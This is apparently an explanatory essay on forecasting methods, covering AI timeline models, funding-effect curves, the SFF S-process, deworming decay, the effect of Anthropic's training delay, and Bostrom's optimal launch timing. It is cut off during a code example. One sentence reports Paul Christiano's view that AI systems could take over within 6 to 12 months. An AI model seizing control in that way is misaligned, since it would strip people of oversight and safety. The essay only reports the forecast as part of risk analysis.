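The December model at first used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo (2026) reported that he had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also lowered the horizon he thought necessary from 3 years to 1, after seeing how good Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was. On a simple exponential trend, the lower horizon alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. His median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

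The required horizon had always been a weak point. In the 2025 model, Lifland put it at 10 years and Jurkovic at 1.5 months. Those values are more than six doublings apart, which is over two years if each doubling takes 4.5 months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two more ways to anchor the model, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The group gives uplift the most weight.

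In the simplest version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for Automated Coder. The excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. Requiring an uplift of 32 instead would add less than four months. The main uncertainty is the present uplift, which researchers can measure today. At his lower bound of 1.04, the date would be spring 2030.

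### Adjusting the output

A model's curve shows what to expect if the model is right. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead each also publish an "all-things-considered" distribution to allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

In January 2026, Lifland's median for Automated Coder was about 1.5 years later than the model's, and his median for TED-AI was 1.5 years earlier. His medians were therefore about three years apart, compared with about six in the model. He thought the model made progress between the two milestones too slow because it left out AI's effect on computer hardware design and on the wider economy.

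In August he chose a later date for the Automated Coder because training data might run short and the model might contain unknown mistakes. The 2025 model's date for a superhuman coder had been December 2028, but he had chosen 2030, and by August he thought his own date was better. He allowed less for unknown mistakes this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly.

Halstead mainly made his curve less confident. He lowered the model's probability of Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. He also limited the time from Automated Coder to TED-AI. In each run he drew a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, and in a quarter of runs he set a minimum of six months.

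These adjustments are hard to check because each one is a judgement about what the model leaves out. According to thezvi, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, moved in November from about 2030 to 2027. If his new date is right, the old model's December 2028 was already too late, and his adjustment to 2030 increased the error.

### What the model adds to judgement

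The November change began when Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Even in Kokotajlo's August version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. One advantage of a model over a single date is that it also makes predictions about the years before the milestone, so forecasters can find out early that something is wrong.

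The group then conditioned on the new estimate by keeping only the simulated runs that matched it. In those runs, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when the group also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The February date deserves little trust by itself. In the remaining runs, several inputs take values that the forecasters had thought improbable, and the group couldn't establish why the model had been wrong. The broader forecast, that such an AI will probably arrive in 2027, is more reliable because it rests on several methods. But most of those methods depend on similar evidence about progress at Anthropic, and thezvi puts the chance of this slightly below 50%.

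Outsiders can inspect the group's assumptions, which is how titotal found the bug, but they can't fully inspect the evidence behind the latest forecast. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report, saying the data could help competitors. Naam also questions the older evidence, arguing in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons measured on benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He says the horizon for work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend implied.

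Direct judgement has no clear advantage in accuracy. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The *AI 2027* scenario overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%.

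The group claims only that, since people have to make decisions that depend on timelines anyway, combining intuition with a model is better than using intuition alone. That seems right, as long as readers don't take a smooth curve as evidence that the forecast is accurate. Thousands of runs can estimate a model's median very precisely, but they can't show whether its equations are right.

Forecasters can reduce this false precision by using several kinds of model. The three ways of anchoring the August model gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date for Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three himself, and the rest of the model was the same, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

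## How does an intervention's effect vary with funding?

To forecast what a grant or a law will achieve, a forecaster needs two distributions of outcomes, one with the intervention and one without it, rather than the single distribution that a timeline curve shows. The effect is the contrast between the two. Forecasters usually summarize it as a difference between averages or, for a yes-or-no outcome, between probabilities.

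Wu and Dworkin (2023), in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding*, call this difference the "but for" impact of a grant. For a project with a single outcome worth u, their formula comes to

u × P(possible) × [P(this project succeeds) − P(someone else succeeds)],

where both probabilities in the brackets assume that nature allows the outcome at all. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a result is possible, and that if it is, the project has a 50% chance of finding it and other researchers would have a 30% chance without the grant. The project's chance of success is 40%, but the grant adds only 16 percentage points. In a trial on Metaculus, Wu and Dworkin set the chance of someone else succeeding to zero, because they had chosen research that universities and companies were unlikely to take up. For most grants that would overstate the effect. (Only one of the two futures ever happens,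 so only half of such a forecast can be checked directly.)

### Seeing high spending and causing it

A forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe if spending on safety is high can be conditional or causal. A conditional forecast gives the risk in worlds where we observe high spending, P(Y | X = x), while a causal forecast gives the risk if somebody makes spending high, which statisticians write as P(Y | do(X = x)).

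Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe. Governments have an 80% chance of spending heavily on safety if it is very dangerous and a 20% chance if it is fairly safe. Heavy spending cuts the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15% in the dangerous case and from 2% to 1% in the safe one.

| Forecast | Risk with heavy spending | Risk with light spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
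| Conditional: we observe the spending | 12.2% | 5.6% | +6.6 points |
| Causal: someone sets the spending | 8% | 11% | −3 points |

Spending reduces the risk in both cases, but the conditional forecast of risk is higher when spending is high, because heavy spending is a sign that AI is dangerous. A funder who read the first row as the effect of spending would stop giving. Question writers can get closer to the causal forecast by asking what would happen if a coin toss decided how much was spent.

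### Total, average and marginal effect

The total effect, B(x), is the expected effect of spending x instead of nothing. The average effect is B(x)/x, and the marginal effect is the slope B′(x), or what the next dollar adds. People often quote the average as "cost-effectiveness", but a funder deciding whether to give more needs the marginal effect.

The three projects below each achieved 20 units with their first $1 million (x is in millions of dollars).

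| Shape | B(x) | First million adds | Second million adds | Fifth million adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20x | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Diminishing | 20√x | 20 | 8.3 | 4.7 |
| S-shaped | 100x² / (x² + 4) | 20 | 30 | 6.2 |

The projects have identical records, but the second million achieves more than three times as much in the project with S-shaped returns as in the one with diminishing returns. Returns are plausibly S-shaped when a project needs a minimum size to work at all. For example, a laboratory can do little until it has bought its equipment.

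With diminishing returns, a funder does best by spreading money across projects until an extra dollar would achieve the same amount in each. That rule can fail for projects with S-shaped returns. A funder with $2 million and two projects identical to the one above gets 50 units by giving everything to one and only 40 by splitting the money.

### How the S-process collects marginal value functions

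A marginal value function gives the value of the next dollar for each amount already given. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly advises the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn on his donations, asks its evaluators for these functions directly. It calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process", and it runs roughly like this:

1. Tallinn chooses a group of recommenders, who read the applications.
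2. For each applicant, a recommender sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how much the curve between those two points bends. By default it is a straight line. Recommenders can also value keeping the money for a later round.
3. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders themselves, and these determine how much money each one directs.
4. A program goes round the recommenders in turn. On each turn it assigns $1,000 of a recommender's money to whichever applicant has the highest marginal value on that person's curves.
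5. The recommenders discuss their disagreements, change their curves and run the program again, until a deadline fixes the result.

Suppose one recommender has two applicants, A and B. The first $1,000 is worth 10 points at A and 6 at B, and the value of each additional $1,000 falls linearly, reaching zero at $400,000 for A and $600,000 for B. With $300,000 to give, the program funds only A until A has $160,000, when another $1,000 would be worth 6 points at either applicant. It then divides the remaining money so that the two marginal values stay equal as they fall. A ends up with $200,000 and B with $100,000, and another $1,000 would be worth 5 points at either. The total value is 2,050 points, compared with 1,875 if A had received everything.

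A donor with $580,000 would give $280,000 to A and $300,000 to B. A is the better choice for a small donor, but B gets more of a large budget. A single score for each applicant could not produce both results.

The same example shows how an applicant can gain by asking for more. If A persuades the recommender that it could use up to $800,000, and the first dollar is still worth 10, the line falls half as fast and A gets the entire $300,000. The recommender can partly correct for this by bending the curve. Three settings also can't describe a project with S-shaped returns, because its marginal value rises before it falls. A recommender who thinks $50,000 would be useless and $500,000 excellent has to enter a false value for the first dollar.

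### What happened in the latest rounds

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the core of the process has not changed since he first served as a recommender in 2021, apart from a new preliminary evaluation. The most recent full results are in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Twelve recommenders across the Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks recommended $34.3 million, above the fund's estimate of $10–20 million.

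Taking turns pools opinions differently from averaging them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the system as favouring projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes. In 2025 the fund also ran a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which used the average of everyone's curves. It supplied $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for the research group FAR AI but nothing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom track. FAR AI probably had many moderate supporters and the institute a few enthusiastic ones, although these amounts also depend on how much each applicant was already getting from other recommenders.

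The Survival and Flourishing Fund had complete curves, so it could recalculate its recommendations for larger budgets in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). With an extra $5 million, SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, would get another $780,000 and METR another $220,000. With an extra $15 million, SecureBio would get $950,000 and METR $1.21 million. Part of this reversal may come from a change in who directs the money, because Tallinn's curves for the recommenders stopped at $5 million and the fund had to extrapolate beyond that.

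For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million through the same three tracks and through separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Mowshowitz reports that recommenders faced more than 200 applications and were supposed to spend 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application before any meetings. He also found it hard to combine many conflicting considerations into one marginal value. A program can use the curves to divide money in steps of $1,000, but the judgments behind many of them must be very rough.

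*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) announces a platform that opens the S-process to other funders, with about $20 million expected in its first round. Evaluators can ignore applications outside their field. If several funders want to support the same project, they share its cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, suppose one funder would bring a project's total funding to $100,000 and another with the same budget would bring it to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 equally, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000.

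### A curve for the whole field

The S-process compares applicants on a scale that each recommender invents. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) instead tried to estimate how all the money for reducing AI risk affects the probability that AGI goes well. They imagined a single funder with $4 billion who can save the money or spend it on research and on influence over AI developers. Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the probability of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness on the day AGI arrives. The model averages over possible arrival dates and finds the best spending schedule.

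They then changed the starting money and solved the model again. The last two columns below are calculated from their results. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Starting money | Probability of success | Gain per extra $1 million since the row above | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 3.2% | – | – |
| $40 million | 4.4% | 3.4 basis points | $0.3 million |
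| $400 million | 9.2% | 1.3 | $0.75 million |
| $2 billion | 21.9% | 0.79 | $1.3 million |
| $4 billion | 31.7% | 0.49 | $2.0 million |
| $4.4 billion | 33.2% | 0.38 | $2.7 million |
| $6 billion | 38.6% | 0.34 | $3.0 million |
| $40 billion | 66.8% | 0.08 | $12 million |

The cost of a basis point rises about fortyfold from the top of the table to the bottom. A funder who applied the second row's rate of 3.4 basis points per million dollars to the whole $4 billion would expect the probability of success to rise by 137 percentage points, which is impossible. The average over the whole $4 billion is about 0.7 basis points per million, still nearly twice the rate the next $400 million would achieve.

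Although success is S-shaped in preparedness, the gain per million falls with each increase in funding in the table. Money buys preparedness with diminishing returns, and a poor funder can save until she has enough to reach the steep part of the curve. Averaging over arrival dates probably smooths the S further. A chart with a logarithmic money axis would nevertheless appear to show increasing returns, because each tenfold increase in money adds more than the one before (1.2 points, then 4.8, 22.5 and 35.1).

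These numbers are now out of date, and Cook and Corlouer stressed that the inputs were their own guesses. Much more money may now be on its way, since Anthropic has sold shares to the public and some of its staff plan to give theirs away. The curve may also depend on where the money comes from. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value, which would shrink many safety funders' budgets. One person he consulted suggested that the smaller budgets might not matter much, because money would be worth far less in a world where AI had stalled. A planner who uses one curve for all scenarios misses this link between AI progress and the value of money.

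### Jones's curve for society as a whole

The economist Charles Jones asked how much of its income a society should spend on preventing AI from killing everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that the risk falls with spending x as

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α determines how quickly spending removes that share. His baseline is a 1% risk over ten years, half of which is removable. He sets α so that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Each additional dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

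Jones prices the risk by valuing an average American life at $10 million, as US agencies do, and counts only people alive today. Spending is optimal when the last dollar taken from consumption buys a dollar's worth of safety. This optimum is 15.8% of GDP a year at the baseline and 8.3% with a risk of 0.5%. When Jones draws the parameters at random from wide ranges, the optimum averages above 8%, but in some draws it is zero, mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

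Solving Jones's equation again with the other inputs at their baseline gives an optimal safety budget of zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. The optimal budget is about 7% of GDP whether that spending would remove 20% or 99% of the removable risk, because safety is a poor purchase at 20% and a little money is enough at 99%. Someone who knew only the recommended budget could not tell which of these Jones believed.

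A general result from computer security gives a way to check the baseline. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions about the curve, the best spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For an exponential curve like Jones's the proof takes two lines. If spending z reduces a loss D to De^(−kz), the best amount is z = ln(kD)/k, so

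z/D = ln(kD) / (kD),

and this ratio is never larger than 1/e, or 37%, whatever k and D are.

Jones's baseline exceeds this limit. He values each person's remaining life at the end of the decade at $7.5 million, so the removable half of a 1% risk is an expected loss of about $37,500 per person, and the limit is about $14,000. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and, by his formula, lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%, which is worth roughly $25,000. The March 2025 version appears to count ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost.

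Counting all ten years of cost has the same effect on the equation as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% answer then applies to a 10% risk and the 8.3% answer to a 5% risk, and at a 1% risk the best choice is to spend nothing. Jones cites survey medians of 5% and 10% for existential risk from AI, so someone who accepts those can still justify very large spending. The argument that even a 1% risk justifies such spending doesn't hold at his baseline effectiveness. It could hold if the first few billion dollars work much better than his curve implies, which is quite possible because so little has been spent.

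Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, don't include an effect curve. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the risk, even on a very low estimate of it, and conclude that society is underinvesting on a huge scale. But willingness to pay is only the most society should spend, and the right budget also depends on what the money can buy. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, gives the example of headphones. He once estimated that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but he shouldn't pay that much because he can get an excellent pair for under $500.

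### Does a guessed curve improve on a guessed number?

The main objection to all these curves is that they are based on almost no data. Nobody can run a trial in which some worlds get more AI safety funding than others. NunoSempere instead estimated how much risk the AI safety community has removed, how many people it has and what they cost. This gave a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk removed, with the top almost 700 times the bottom. That range is for a single average, and a curve requires several more quantities that are at least as uncertain.

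The choice of formula also limits which forecasts can be expressed. In Jones's function, more spending always reduces the risk, whatever values φ and α take within Jones's ranges. A commenter on the post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (an "oom" is a factor of ten) feared that $100 billion a year would do more harm than good, since many people in the field already think that others in it are making things worse. A forecaster who shares that fear needs a function in which risk can rise with spending.

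But a single figure contains the same guesses. Anyone who calls a basis point worth buying at $3 million has assumed something about how much other money there will be, and anyone who applies that price to a large budget has assumed that the effect grows in proportion to spending. NunoSempere notes that his own threshold would need revising if another billionaire came along. When the guesses are written as a function, other people can change them and see what happens, or find that the answer violates a general limit. In Gilson's (2026) article for Stanford's business school, Jones said he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

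This reply is convincing for large funders. The curve's shape matters a great deal to someone distributing $30 million, and even a rough curve will prevent mistakes like expecting a gain of 137 percentage points. Someone giving $10,000 needs only the marginal value at the level of funding she expects the project to reach, because her gift hardly moves the project along the curve.

A planner has to choose one budget before she knows the true curve, so she should average each possible budget's outcomes over all the curves she considers plausible, including any on which money does harm, and then pick the budget with the best average. Jones's average of more than 8% instead comes from finding the best budget separately for each random draw, as if the planner knew the true curve each time.

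## How does an effect vary with time and with age?

A funding curve doesn't show when a benefit arrives or how long it lasts. Two programmes with the same effect in their first year can differ severalfold in their total effect over a lifetime, and usually nobody has measured the effect in most of those years.

### Does the benefit of deworming fade?

GiveWell, which searches for cost-effective charities, has funded programmes that give schoolchildren cheap drugs against parasitic worms. It hopes mainly to raise their income in adulthood, and nearly all the evidence for that effect comes from one experiment in Kenya. Researchers surveyed the participants about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. On average, treatment had raised income or consumption by about 11.5% (0.109 in natural logarithms). GiveWell found this implausibly large and cut it to about 1.4%. It then assumed that the gain starts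 eight years after treatment and stays constant for 40 years, 28 of which fall after the last survey.

In *Deworming and decay* (Happier Lives Institute, 2022), McGuire, Dupret and Plant objected that the surveys don't show a constant gain. The gain was 0.234 in the first survey, 0.185 in the second and 0.066 in the third, a fall of about 12% a year. When they applied that decline to GiveWell's model, the total benefit dropped from 0.115 to 0.047. This put nearly all the deworming charities that GiveWell recommended below its funding bar of ten times the value of cash transfers.

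This 60% cut came from a slightly uneven comparison, because GiveWell's constant curve discounted future benefits by 4% a year and the decaying curve did not. With no discount in either, the constant curve totals 40 times the first year's gain and the decaying curve totals 8.3 times, a cut of about 80%. With the discount in both, the cut is 68%.

The curve's starting value made a bigger difference. McGuire and his co-authors had started their decaying curve at GiveWell's existing value, an average over all three surveys, but a curve that falls through three points has to start above their average. Alex Cohen of GiveWell replied that the first year's value should be about twice as high, which doubles the total to 0.094, 18% below the original. In 2023 McGuire and colleagues called this a reasonable choice and changed their estimate of the cut from 60–70% to 10–30%.

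In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen explains that GiveWell eventually corrected its estimate by giving equal weight to a constant curve and a decaying one. The last total below is the average of the two.

| Curve | Gain in income at 10, 15 and 20 years | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell, constant | 1.4%, 1.4%, 1.4% | 0.115 |
| Happier Lives Institute, 2022 | falls by 12% a year | 0.047 |
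| GiveWell, decaying | 1.6%, 1.5%, 1.3% | 0.093 |
| GiveWell, equal weights | – | 0.104 |

GiveWell's decaying curve falls by only about 2% a year, although it comes from the same surveys. Cohen adjusted each survey's result separately towards a prior belief of a 1% gain in every year. He kept 7% of the first, 8% of the second and 19% of the third, so most of the decline disappeared.

Cohen gave the decaying curve only half the weight because the estimates are noisy and the surveys differed. For example, many participants were still in school at the first survey, and the researchers didn't count farm profits until the second. He also looked at ten other long-term studies of childhood conditions and programmes. Three suggested that effects shrink over time, two suggested that they grow, and five were mixed. GiveWell initially estimated that accounting for decay since 2019 would have reduced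 the $55 million it recommended for deworming by $2–8 million.

McGuire and his co-authors had complained that GiveWell's result depended almost entirely on its prior beliefs, and the new curve still largely does. But three noisy surveys can't establish a 12% decline over 40 years either. A modest decline with wide uncertainty seems a fair reading.

The value of deworming also depends on how many years of treatment a place has already had. In Kenya, the share of people with soil-transmitted worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22. GiveWell (2025) acknowledges that its model compares continued treatment with the infection risk before any programme began, which probably overstates the benefit of another year. The model should instead use the infection rates that would follow if treatment stopped now, which depend on how fast the worms come back. GiveWell is gradually withdrawing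 from deworming, partly for this reason.

### How six weeks at one company become days for the field

The effect of delaying AI is the difference between a timeline curve with the delay and one without it. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. In a post on the announcement, Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the six weeks.

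The main reason is that other companies keep going. Let A be the date on which Anthropic would reach some milestone, R the date for its fastest rival, and d the delay to Anthropic's date. The field reaches the milestone when the first company does, so the field's delay is

min(A + d, R) − min(A, R).

If the rival is ahead, the field loses nothing. If Anthropic is ahead by less than d, the field's loss equals Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic is ahead by d or more, the field loses the full d.

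The delay can vary widely around its median. Suppose, as a simplified example, that Anthropic's lead is equally likely to be anything from 90 days behind to 90 days ahead, and that its own date slips by the full 42 days. There is then a 50% chance that the field is not delayed at all and a 27% chance that it is delayed by all 42 days. The median delay is zero but the mean is 16 days, so a planner who looked only at the median could dismiss the delay too quickly.

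The example probably overstates the slip at Anthropic, since a training run that starts in January can use methods and chips that weren't ready in November. It also leaves out any reaction from rivals, who could copy the pause or use the time to catch up.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead and still barely change when the first company develops advanced AI. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that, as a result, no company wants to slow down first, even if every company thinks a slowdown would make AI safer.

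Outsiders also can't check when Anthropic would otherwise have started. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says nobody outside the company saw the original November plan, though it accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. If the run would have been delayed anyway, the effect of the decision is less than six weeks even at Anthropic.

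When every company waits, A and R both move by d, and so does the field's date. This is why Lifland expected the compulsory wait he also modelled to delay the field by about two months rather than a few days. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed a much longer delay, through a coordinated slowdown that would put off superintelligence until 2040.

A shift in dates can also be expressed as a change in probability. If a delay moves the whole cumulative curve later by d, the chance of arrival by date t falls from F(t) to F(t − d), a drop of roughly d times the density. If a forecaster spreads 50 percentage points of probability evenly over 2027, a two-month delay lowers the chance of arrival by any date late that year by about 8 points, and a 2.5-day delay lowers it by about a third of a point. The same delays would change the probability much less in a decade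 when the cumulative curve is nearly flat.

### Who lives to see advanced AI?

Many people now alive would die before 2040. To find someone's chance of living to see advanced AI, a forecaster can combine a timeline curve with a life table, which gives the chance of surviving from any age to any later one:

P(a) = Σ f(t) × S(a, t),

where f(t) is the probability that AI arrives t years from now and S(a, t) is the chance that a person aged a is still alive then.

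On Kokotajlo's January 2026 curve, TED-AI has a 28%, 35% and 13% chance of arriving in the first three presidential terms. If arrivals in those terms come after about two, five and nine years, an 80-year-old woman with typical American death rates has roughly a 90%, 75% and 50% chance of being alive for them. Her chance of seeing TED-AI by 2037 is then 0.28 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.13 × 0.50, or 58%. For a 40-year-old it is about 75%, almost the whole 76% probability of arrival by then. The remaining 24% adds very little to the older woman's chance but could add a lot to the younger one's, depending on how much of it is the probability that TED-AI never arrives.

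In 2023 a pseudonymous forecaster born in 2001 extended this calculation to what happens after AGI arrives. He or she took a timeline with a median of 2034 from Metaculus, American death rates, and a personal estimate of humanity's chance of surviving AGI that rose with later arrival dates. If humanity survived, there was an 80% chance that AI would eventually solve ageing, after five years on average. The simulation gave these results for its author:

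| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies because of AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before anyone solves ageing | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

With much later timelines and a risk that started at 15% and fell to 1% by 2060, the probability of death from AGI dropped to 1–4% for most ages. The result therefore depends heavily on the risk estimate, which is a guess, although the life table is reliable. One reader also thought five years was far too short for a cure, since researchers studying ageing have to wait for people to age.

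The 2034 median now looks late. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. If AGI arrives earlier, people have less time to die of other causes first, so more of their total risk of death depends on whether AGI goes well. A delay would let some people survive AGI who would otherwise have died from it, but some who would have lived to see it would die first.

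### Bostrom's best delay for people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to find the delay that balances these two effects. He counts only people now alive and assumes they have 40 years left on average. In his model, if AI goes well, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

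If the only options are to launch now or never, launching gives a longer expected life whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

The more interesting model lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), p₀ the risk today, and r the continuous rate at which the risk falls. Another year of waiting removes rp of the risk and adds a year of ordinary life, worth m₁ of the long life ahead. It costs m₀(1 − p), the chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well. People should stop waiting when these balance, which gives

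t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the formula gives zero or less, they should launch at once. The table below, calculated from it, gives the best delay in years.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | now | now | now | now | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | now | now | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | now | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
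| 80% | 14 | 18 | 14 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

A long delay is worthwhile only if the risk is high and progress in reducing it is fairly slow. A short delay is enough if progress is very fast. If it is very slow, waiting lowers the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime.

Take the case of a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, where the best delay for the average person is 9.4 years. A 20-year-old with 60 years left should want to wait 12.7 years, until the risk is 13%. An 80-year-old with nine years left should want to launch immediately, because she would accept any risk up to 51%. Their expected remaining years of life under three launch dates are:

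| Launch date | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 700 | 700 |
| After 3.6 years | 871 | 620 |
| After 12.7 years | 996 | 303 |

The middle date gives the highest total if the two count equally. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to the worst-off should launch even earlier, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait.

However, the constant death rate overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or about 0.8% of the world's population a year, but his model has 2.5% dying each year from the start. The formula's balance depends on the death rate at the time, not on the lifetime average. With American death rates, which rise with age, the same rule has the 20-year-old wait 25 to 30 years and the 80-year-old two or three. The two waits still differ, but both are longer than the simple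 model implies.

Other changes to the model can lengthen or shorten the delay. If people discount future years by 3%, the 9.4-year delay becomes 11.3 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, it falls to 6.7 years. A breakthrough in ordinary anti-ageing medicine would mean far fewer deaths during a delay. In Bostrom's example, age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, after which about as many people would die during a 50-year delay as would die during a ten-year delay now.

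Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and then to slow down. In most versions of his model that assume this, the best plan is to pause for some months or a few years soon after AGI exists. In some, it is also worth speeding up development beforehand to reach AGI sooner.

In his last version, nobody knows the initial risk, but researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. For example, a system with a 30% risk fails a test 30% of the time. The best plan is then a rule that maps test results to a decision, which does better than any fixed launch date. People launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing.

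### Objections to the model

Critics' strongest objection is that the model treats human extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, though many living people care about their children's future and about humanity continuing. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse this standpoint as the whole truth and was working out one part of a more complex view. He added that voters and governments give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now. The critics answered that giving future people less weight is very different from giving them none.

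The omission has a large effect on the best delay. If extinction counts as an additional loss of 1,400 years for each living person, as much as that person hopes to gain, the best delay in the 50% case rises from 9.4 years to about 17. If the additional loss is ten times as large, the best delay rises to about 39 years. The short delays the model produces therefore result mostly from its moral starting point. The critics also point out that some outcomes, such as permanent servitude, could be worse than death, which would be another reason to wait.

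The rates of safety progress are also guesses. At a 50% risk, the recommendation is to launch now if the risk falls by 1% a year, but to wait almost nine years if it falls by 5%, and no data can show which rate is correct. Bostrom responds by showing results for a very wide range of values and saying that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. The wide range avoids false precision, but it also means the recommended delay can be almost anything from zero to several decades.

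Nobody can simply choose the date, either. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator. But the pause ends once a rival catches up, and he estimates that current leads are a few months. That might be enough for the short pause he favours after AGI exists. A nine-year delay would require every country able to build AGI to agree, and he warns that some might cheat or that the ban might never end.

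## Can a forecaster submit the function itself?

Bostrom gives the best delay as a formula that readers can evaluate with their own estimates of the risk. Forecasting platforms rarely accept formulas. They usually ask for one probability or one distribution per question, so someone with a view about GDP in every year to 2100 has to enter dozens of separate forecasts.

In an August 2020 talk, Ozzie Gooen argued that forecasters should want "functions that return distributions". His example was a COVID-19 dashboard where users picked a place and an indicator, such as daily deaths, and saw a projection for every date. The dashboard was in effect a function, but outsiders could not easily call it from their own programs. In May 2024 the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), where Gooen works, developed the idea into a proposal for forecasting tournaments. In the proposal, a "scorable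 function" is a program that returns a probabilistic forecast for any permitted input and that a platform can score by running it.

### From a question to a score

The organisers of such a tournament first fix the inputs and the output. In one of QURI's examples, the inputs are a month between January 2024 and December 2026, the Federal Reserve's interest rate and the unemployment rate, and the output is a distribution for US inflation. Forecasters submit code that fits this description and can replace it whenever they change their minds. The platform stores the code and runs it whenever somebody wants a forecast. At the end, it scores every version by a rule announced in advance.

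The simplest case has one input. Suppose the question is whether a company will release its next AI model this year. A forecaster starts at 90% on 1 January and wants to come down to 10% by 31 December if there has been no release:

```
chance(day) = 0.90 - 0.80 * (day - 1) / 364
```

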